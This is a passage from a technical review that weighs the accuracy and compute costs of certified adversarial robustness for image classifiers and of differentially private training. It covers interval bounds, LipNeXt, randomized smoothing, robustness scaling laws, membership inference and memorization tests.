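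The adaptation lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks use positive and negative weights that partly cancel, as in the subtraction above, but such weights only widen the intervals. Training on the bounds therefore pushes the network towards smaller weights and simpler functions, which researchers call over-regularization. Cohen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which training with an earlier bounding method left many of the network's weights at exactly zero.

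Tighter methods track how neurons depend on one another, usually by enclosing each ReLU's possible outputs between straight lines. They need more computation and, surprisingly, training with them does not always produce better networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best results still come from the loose intervals. Newer training methods ease the over-regularization instead. SABR propagates a smaller box around a likely adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes the loss from the bounds with the loss from an actual attack. The resulting networks are more accurate, but fast interval bounds can certify fewer of their predictions.

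Developers then need a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves the prediction robust or finds a change that breaks it. This is difficult because some ReLUs could have either negative or positive inputs within the allowed box. A verifier can split each of these ReLUs into two cases and check them separately, but 30 of them can produce more than a billion combinations. Good bounds usually eliminate most cases early. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst case.

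Kaulen and colleagues measured verification time for small CIFAR-10 networks at an l∞ radius of 2/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying their selected networks took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing the comparison between methods, so most of the extra time achieved very little.

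### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

All three methods lose accuracy, but better methods might recover it unless robustness itself conflicts with accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where the conflict is unavoidable. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean of η times the label, where η is very small, and a standard deviation of 1.

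With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then look like those of the opposite class, and a classifier that uses their average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

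Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. To reach 99%, it must be right in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong feature is misleading, so it has to weight the weak features above the strong one, which makes it wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

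More training data would not help, because the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy is in the data distribution itself. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, robustness here raises the floor E, so no amount of data or compute would bring a robust classifier to 99% clean accuracy. Real tasks may or may not resemble this one, which requires that an attacker can make one class look like the other with small changes.

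Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in four common datasets were much farther apart than the changes researchers usually allow an attacker. If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label each input with the class of the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves the original image nearer than any image of another class, so the label stays correct. A classifier can therefore be both perfectly accurate and robust to such changes, without its scores changing quickly anywhere near the images.

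This argument removes the conflict in principle but does not give a way to train the classifier. The rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. Distances within a finite dataset also cannot prove that the classes are separate on images that might appear later. Still, the result suggests that much of the accuracy lost on images comes from limited data, models and training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize to new images, and it stresses the amount of training data.

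### How much more data and how many more parameters

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much more data robustness requires in a simple task. Each example has d features and belongs to one of two classes. The classes have opposite averages, and each example is its class average plus Gaussian noise. They set the noise level so that one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error.

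A simple calculation shows why robustness takes more training examples. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 features, each with an average of +1 or −1 for a given class and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use one example of the class as its weights, multiply them by the features of a new input and add up the results. For a new example of that class, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is nearly always positive and the classifier is nearly always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 can therefore lower the total by about 0.25 × 4 × 10,000 = 10,000, enough to cancel it. If the classifier instead averages 100 training examples to get its weights, their noise shrinks tenfold and the same attack lowers the total by only about 2,500.

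In general, the number of examples needed for robustness at an l∞ radius of ε grows in proportion to ε²√d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever model it uses. Robustness here multiplies the data needed by a factor that depends on d, so a developer with enough data could achieve it without losing accuracy.

The multiplier also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any small change and needs no extra data. This may explain why robustness is easier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) fitted the training set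 almost perfectly but was right on only 47% of attacked test images. This gap is consistent with the dataset being too small, although newer networks do much better.

Robustness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d features each. Under their assumptions, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

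√(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples at all takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd. Private training pushes in the opposite direction, since the best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), because a slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on most high-dimensional inputs. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p clearly different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

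Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the estimate highly speculative. They had to guess the effective number of dimensions, which is much smaller than the number of pixels because real images vary in limited ways.

The law rests on three main assumptions: the labels contain some noise that the model partly fits, the parameters are not extremely large, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes slowly changing functions nearly constant. The law may not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without the third assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound as the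 original law under a weaker version of isoperimetry, but only for models that are not too large compared with the dataset. For much larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p, so a smooth fit might take only n√d parameters, which is a hundred times fewer than the original law requires when the inputs have 10,000 dimensions.

Size alone may not be enough either, since the law gives only a minimum size. Peter cites a study in which random features models, a simple type, remained fragile however many parameters they had, while another type became robust at about the size Bubeck and Sellke predicted.

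## What certified robustness has cost, and how the cost changes with scale

A network trained for certified robustness classifies fewer ordinary images correctly than an unconstrained network would, and it can certify only some of the images it gets right. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) reflects both losses, so a low CRA alone does not show which is larger.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert measured both accuracy losses on one network built from Lipschitz-bounded layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only one number in the loss function. In one run, the loss depended only on the relative sizes of the class scores, so it did not reward large margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy, but its certified robust accuracy (CRA) at an l2 radius of 36/255 was zero. In another run, the loss rewarded large margins,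 and the network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA. Training for certificates therefore lowered clean accuracy by 16.4 points, and certified accuracy was a further 15.1 points lower.

A radius of 36/255 is small. An attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by only about 0.65 brightness steps.

### The best Lipschitz-bounded networks

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, beat earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on nearly every standard test. The table gives its best results in percent. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small images in 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

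| Test and l2 radius | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA | Drop from clean to certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 512 million | 92.7 | 68.6 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 512 million | 92.7 | 55.8 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 8.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 |
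| ImageNet, 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 18.6 |

For the two CIFAR tests, Hu and colleagues added training images from a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the baseline. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best unconstrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, some 7 points above LipNeXt. The gap on ImageNet is much wider. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an ordinary classifier with 305 million parameters that scored 88.6%. The two LipNeXt models have over six times as many parameters and score 32 and 48 points lower. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller ordinary classifier that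 scored 81.4%, which is 24 and 40 points above the LipNeXt models. With either baseline, the ImageNet models lose more clean accuracy than they lose between clean and certified accuracy, so most of the loss occurs on ordinary images, even when no one attacks.

None of these baselines is LipNeXt's own architecture without the constraint, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the networks. Prach and Lampert's experiment avoids this problem, but it used only CIFAR-10.

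Developers can choose whether a model loses accuracy at small radii or at large ones. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each radius, and aiming for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 (about seven times as far) lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the older network AOL has a clean accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters. But at a radius of 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% of the images and LipNeXt 43.3%. A single CRA figure is therefore of little use for judging which of two methods is more efficient unless the clean accuracy is also given.

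### Training time that belongs to the method

LipNeXt also trained about 14 times as fast per parameter as BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network from 2025. Hu and colleagues timed one pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 chips. LipNeXt, with 1 billion parameters, took 8.9 minutes, while BRONet, with 86 million, took 10.5.

Both networks use orthogonal matrices to keep their Lipschitz constants at 1, but they compute those matrices differently. BRONet performs its convolutions (operations that combine each pixel with its neighbours) through Fourier transforms, which require complex numbers. Common training software handles complex numbers only at high precision, so BRONet cannot use the fast 16-bit arithmetic of modern chips. An earlier network, LiResNet, also had to train at higher precision because it sometimes produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format.

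LipNeXt avoids both problems. At each step, its optimizer multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small matrix, which gives another orthogonal matrix. Calculating the exponential exactly takes a lot of computing, but large models train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are nearly exact. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (a pass through the training data) the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Omitting this correction lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by about a point.

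Hu and colleagues also removed the convolutions. They proved that the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts of the image, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position, which needs no parameters and very little computation. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

LipNeXt and BRONet offer the same kind of certificate, so most of BRONet's training time per parameter was due to its method rather than to certified robustness itself. An estimate of the compute overhead of certified training based on BRONet would have been far too high. LipNeXt's own overhead is unclear because Hu and colleagues did not time an ordinary network on the same machine.

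Faster training has so far improved accuracy only a little. At 36/255 on ImageNet, BRONet's CRA was 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. The LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters, trained without generated images, reached 41.2%. Generated images thus added 3.1 points to the smaller network's CRA, nearly as much as the 3.6 points gained from LipNeXt's new design and 23 times as many parameters.

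### Smoothing and the cost of each prediction

Randomized smoothing loses less clean accuracy but needs far more computation for each certified prediction. The classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images in 2019 had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. At the same radius, this raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31%, or to 33% if they could use the classifier's internals to train the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues went further by combining two existing networks, with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model as the denoiser and the 305-million-parameter classifier behind it. They ran 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image through both networks, so one certificate took about 20,000 forward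 passes, compared with one for a Lipschitz-bounded network.

Lei and colleagues merged the two networks, so each noisy copy takes one pass through one network. They trained the network to produce similar internal representations for versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy images. They compared their model, rRCM, with earlier methods on 500 ImageNet images, including a rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method with the smaller classifier. The comparison also included DensePure, which removes the noise in several steps and takes a vote over repeated attempts.

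| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| DensePure, five votes | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 18.4 |
| rRCM, standard size | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
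| rRCM, standard size | 100,000 | 53 s | 76.8 | 63.0 | 45.6 | 28.0 |
| rRCM, deeper | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

With the same number of copies, rRCM was about 39 times as fast as the denoiser and classifier, and more accurate at every radius. Here too, most of the earlier overhead came from the particular method used to meet the requirement. Using a tenth as many copies cut the time by nearly 90% and lowered accuracy by at most one point in the table.

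An ordinary classifier of the same size as rRCM's standard version scores 81.4%, and rRCM at radius 0 is only 4 to 5 points lower. This gap somewhat understates the loss of accuracy, because Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of three noise levels, and each row in the table appears to give the best result at each radius. The model for light noise (σ = 0.25) cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, even if it gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label. A developer who wants certificates at a radius of 2 must therefore use a model with lower clean accuracy than the first column shows.

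Even so, smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt does. At a radius of 1, the deeper rRCM model certifies 51.2% and LipNeXt 22.4%. At a radius of 0.5, rRCM certifies 64.0%. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so rRCM must certify at least 64.0% at 36/255 (0.14), where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. rRCM was tested on 500 images, so chance could shift its figures by a few points, but not by 20. The two are closer on CIFAR-10. The standard rRCM model certifies 61.4% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). However, rRCM's clean accuracy is 83.6%, well below LipNeXt's 92.7%.

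Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one chip would take 58 days with the deeper rRCM model and three and a half days with the fastest version in the table. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations of smoothing have covered at most 1,000 images because certification takes so long.

### Certificates against l∞ changes

Two methods from 2026 combine distillation with training on interval bounds, the usual approach for l∞ certificates. The teacher is a network of the same design that was trained on attacked images and is accurate but almost impossible to certify. The student is trained to match the teacher's internal features in CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) and its predictions in AD-CERT (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

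| Test and l∞ radius | Interval bounds alone | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 67.7 / 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 25.7 / 18.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | not given | 28.6 / 14.1 | not given | not given |

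The newer methods gained about 9 points of certified accuracy over well-tuned plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, but almost nothing at 8/255. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded design for l∞ changes, does best at the larger radius. De Palma suspects that networks with ordinary ReLU activations have a fundamental limit at that radius. If so, that part of the lost accuracy is due to the type of network, since SortNet has already exceeded the limit.

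The half-point differences between CC-Dist and AD-CERT are weak evidence that either method is better, because the choice of teacher and settings can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of method. When the AD-CERT team retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.8%, about 5 points below De Palma's average over six runs.

All the networks in these two columns have seven layers, so a fairer baseline is the 89.9% clean accuracy that the AD-CERT team reached by training the same design without interval bounds. Comparing them with an unconstrained accuracy of about 100% would attribute some of the weakness of a small network to certification. Against the 89.9% baseline, AD-CERT lost at least 11 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and at least 36 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was a further 14 points below its clean accuracy at 2/255 and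 18 points below at 8/255.

One parameter in AD-CERT's loss function sets the weight of the interval bounds. As this weight decreased in tests on Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, so too much weight on the bounds lowers both kinds of accuracy. As the weight decreased further, certified accuracy collapsed because the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

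### Larger models

To see how the loss changes with size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt models of different widths and depths on 400 ImageNet classes, for a radius of 1. The five models below all have 32 layers, and the parameter count roughly doubles with each row.

| Width | Clean accuracy | CRA | Drop | Share of correct predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 57% |
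| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 | 56% |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 19.6 | 57% |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 20.3 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 58% |

The widest model has about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. Its clean accuracy is 11.2 points higher and its CRA is 7.1 points higher, so the gap between the two measures is larger. But the share of correct predictions that the model could certify hardly changed. Larger models certify more images mainly because they classify more of them correctly.

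Each doubling of the number of parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of a plateau. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers raised CRA from 26.2% to 26.9%, and going to 128 layers lowered it to 26.8%. Among models with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers did best.

Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised LipNeXt's CRA on all 1,000 classes from 21.1% to 22.4% at a radius of 1. At 1.3 points per doubling, LipNeXt would need about 22 more doublings, or some four million times as many parameters, to match the 51.2% of the deeper rRCM model. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but it suggests that size alone will not close the gap. Smoothing also improved with size across the three sizes of rRCM that Lei and colleagues tested, and they saw no plateau yet.

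### Robust overfitting

On a small dataset, enlarging a model can lower its certified accuracy at larger perturbation radii. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without generated images, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 71.2% to 73.2%. But certified accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255.

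Researchers call this robust overfitting. A large network can achieve low training loss by placing its decision boundaries far from every training image, but those boundaries may pass close to new images. The network may still classify a new image correctly, but with too small a margin for a certificate. Accuracy at the largest radius falls first because it requires the widest margins.

To produce an extreme case, Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without the usual random changes to the images. One network certified nearly all its training images even at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images at every radius. The Lipschitz constraint therefore allows a network to fit this amount of data robustly, but the wide margins do not generalize to new images.

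### More data

If the margins fail to generalize, more training images should help. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by doubling the epochs whenever they halved the data. Each doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. Training longer on the same images also helped at first, but the gains soon shrank.

With the full 50,000 images, CRA was about 62%. If it kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the data, a network would need a little over six more doublings to match the 93% clean accuracy of the same architecture trained without regard to margins. That is about 4 million images, an equivalent data multiplier of roughly 80. The true multiplier is probably higher, because CRA has to level off as it approaches 100%, as it already does on the easier MNIST digits.

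Prach and Lampert also constructed a task in which the multiplier has no useful limit. Each input has d − 1 large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can get every label right by reading only the tiny feature. But an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for every combination of large features. Thirty large features have about a billion combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no method can learn it from a realistic amount of data.

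CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this task. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly from what remained, while a Lipschitz-bounded one certified only 9%, no better than chance. Ordinary classifiers can therefore use faint patterns that an attacker could easily overwrite.

Generated images can provide more data. They changed the CIFAR-10 results of the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters as follows.

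| | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without generated images | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| With generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Gain | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

The gain from generated images grows with the radius, as expected if the images mainly reduce robust overfitting. With these images, doubling the model to 512 million parameters raised accuracy at all three radii, but by less than a percentage point at the two larger radii.

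Generated images help less than real ones, however. The set that Hu and colleagues used has about a million images, which multiplies the dataset by about 21. At 5 points per doubling, that should have added about 22 points at 36/255, but it added 6. Part of the shortfall comes from the flattening near 100%. Prach and Lampert suspect that image quality also contributes, and their own networks gained less and less from generated images unless the model grew too. The team that produced the set Hu and colleagues used filtered it with a model trained on 940 million images, so adding these images to a small dataset indirectly uses a large one.

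### A scaling law for robustness without certificates

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how robustness scales. They measured empirical robustness, meaning accuracy under strong attacks with no proof of robustness. They studied adversarial training (training on attacked images) on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, which came from three generators at seven levels of quality. They measured quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and equals zero when these match. They then fitted the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues but let B and E depend on image quality. Worse images change how much additional data help and raise the floor E. When fitted to four of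 the quality levels, the formula accurately predicted the losses at two others.

With good images, increasing compute raised the best model size and the best number of images at about the same rate, as it does for ordinary language models. With the worst images, it was better to put most of the extra compute into a larger model. The law also showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training compute. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same compute beat it by about one point, so part of the apparent overhead of robustness had again come from poor settings.

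The team's best network, trained on 500 million generated images along with the real ones, reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack, about 3 points above the previous record in 2024. Its training took more than 10^21 FLOPs, a very large amount for such small images. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, one for the output and two for the gradient. Ten rounds of attack add another 20, and the more complicated loss brings the total to 27.

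When Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated the law to unlimited compute and perfect images, predicted accuracy under attack levelled off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, along with the originals. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images. Assuming that people would label all the other test images correctly, the team estimated human accuracy under attack at 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

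In 727 of the images, the attack seemed to have changed what the picture showed. Some no longer contained a recognisable object, and others clearly looked like something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. A classifier is not obviously better for giving such an image its original label. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Some of the floor E is therefore due to a fault in the test rather than a cost of robustness.

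By this law, reaching the human level would still take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited data. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for the team's best network and more than a million times that used for Chinchilla. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates the fitted curve by about nine orders of magnitude and covers only one dataset, one family of networks and one size of attack. The human estimate also comes from only three people, who did not face attacks aimed at human vision. But the law would have to overestimate the required compute by a factor of millions for scaling today's methods to be feasible, even on such a simple task.

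Scale also improves robustness only slowly when developers do not train for it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, most of them not trained for robustness, that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks visibly changed the pictures, for example by overlaying geometric patterns, pasting in objects or rendering them in an artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects overlap. At 3.2 points per tenfold increase, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by less than 14 points. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, had learned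 from a carefully selected set of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web came close to its robustness but did not match it.

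## The cost of a property and the cost of proving it

A model may keep its training data secret, or resist every small change to its input, without anyone being able to prove it. Brau and colleagues describe robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Training on heavily altered images can make a network very hard to fool without giving its developer a way to prove it. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary. But that distance may be so small that a slight change to the input changes the classification.

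A network's certified accuracy is a proven lower limit on the share of images it classifies correctly and robustly. Its accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack may exist. In private training, ε is a proven upper limit on how much the model can leak, and an attack gives a lower limit. Part of the overhead of both kinds of training therefore comes from making the model behave well, and the rest comes from making its good behaviour provable. Researchers can measure the first part alone only by training models without requiring a proof and then attacking them as hard as they can.

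### Private behaviour without a useful guarantee

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared DP-SGD on image classifiers with five heuristic defences, which aim to protect training data but come with no proof. They tested each defence with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the example and some without, and checks which group's responses to the example are closer to the target model's. Aerni and colleagues measured the share of training examples that the attack identified when it misidentified only one in a thousand examples from outside the training data.

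Differential privacy limits this share to e^ε times the rate of false accusations, plus δ. At ε = 2, the attack can identify at most about 0.74% of the training examples. The limit reaches 100% at about ε = 6.9, so guarantees with a larger ε do not constrain the attack at this rate of false accusations.

Averages over a dataset hide the worst cases. On CIFAR-10 networks with no defence, the attack identified about 4% of training images, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Finding that image required training 20,000 models. For the main comparison, Aerni and colleagues used only 64 models per defence and 500 canaries, which are examples chosen to be as easy to detect as the most vulnerable real ones. Mislabelled images often work well as canaries. Each canary was in the training data of half the models.

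The heuristic defences protected privacy poorly. One trains its final model only on synthetic images, never on private ones. It appeared to be among the most private in the average test, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries. Another scrambles the confidence scores that attacks usually rely on, but an attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as much leakage. Across the five defences, leakage measured on canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as on randomly chosen images.

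Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its privacy guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with an ε above 10^8, which formally permits almost any leak, yet heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. A second version reached 88% with an ε above 3,000, and the most private heuristic defence leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. Two heuristic defences reached 92 to 93% but leaked far more, and DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection at around 92%.

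These results let us roughly divide up the accuracy lost to privacy on CIFAR-10. The network that De and colleagues trained at ε = 8 scored 81.4%, about 14 points below the same kind of network trained without privacy. The 91% model is only about 4 points below that baseline. The other 10 or so points are therefore lost in getting the formal guarantee, along with whatever extra protection the stronger noise gives against real attacks. The split is approximate because the two teams used different networks. It also assumes that nobody finds a much better attack on the 91% model, which has no meaningful ε and so is only a heuristic defence.

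The analysis of DP-SGD is tight, meaning that some contrived dataset and attacker would produce as much leakage as the formal limit allows. The measured leakage is far below that limit because ordinary photographs are much easier to protect than the contrived dataset.

### What language models repeat

Google also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text, which is a more visible kind of leak. The team took about a million samples of that text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. *VaultGemma* reports no matches, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model repeated some of its training text, though the rate fell over time as Google changed the architecture and the training recipe. VaultGemma used the older recipe of Gemma 2, so those changes cannot explain its result.

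The falling rates of the ordinary models suggest that developers can get part of this property without any privacy noise. The test covered only one noise level, so it also doesn't show whether VaultGemma needed that much noise. But a sample can miss rare cases. If Google had drawn the million samples at random from all 12.7 billion training sequences, finding no matches would still be compatible with a rate of about 3 in a million, or about 38,000 memorized sequences. The formal guarantee applies to every sequence, including untested ones.

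McKenna and colleagues note that at ε = 1,000 the noise is too weak to give a model meaningful formal protection against membership inference. Yet the best number of training tokens per parameter followed the pattern at ε = 1 more closely than the pattern without noise. A developer who uses DP-SGD only as a heuristic defence may therefore still have to train a much smaller model on many more tokens.

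The loss depends far more on ε. In McKenna and colleagues' scaling law, raising ε from 1 to 64 with data from 10 million people more than halves the loss. They also cite experiments in which even values of ε above 1,000 stopped reconstruction attacks, which try to recover whole training examples. A developer who worries only about reconstruction and trusts those experiments could avoid most of the increase in loss by giving up the proof.

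### The attacker that the proof assumes

Ertan and van Dijk calculated how much noise the proof itself requires. In their setting, training shuffles the data and makes one pass through it in M updates, so each record influences exactly one update. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the gradients of every record except the target. The attacker subtracts those gradients, reducing each update to a single number, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

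If the record was absent, all M numbers are pure noise. If it was present, one of them is higher by up to 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. The largest of M pure noise values is typically around √(2 ln M), so a shift greater than this tends to stand out, and the attacker only has to look at the largest number. To prevent this, the noise must satisfy

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

With less noise and 5,000 updates, the attacker can bring the sum of its false-alarm and missed-detection rates down to about 0.55 or less, compared with 1 for random guessing.

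The required noise falls very slowly as training gets longer. With batches of 256, one pass through ImageNet takes about 5,000 updates and requires σ of at least 0.24. One pass through LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion captioned images, takes about 23 million updates and still requires σ of at least 0.17.

On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29. After ten passes through the training data, a network trained with that much noise reached 40.4% accuracy, compared with 80.1% without noise. Even then, ε was at least 103.7, which is too high for a meaningful guarantee. This comparison overstates the accuracy lost to privacy, because Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for a network without noise. With batches of 512, the threshold is higher, at 0.33, but accuracy fell less, from 70.5% to 59.8%.

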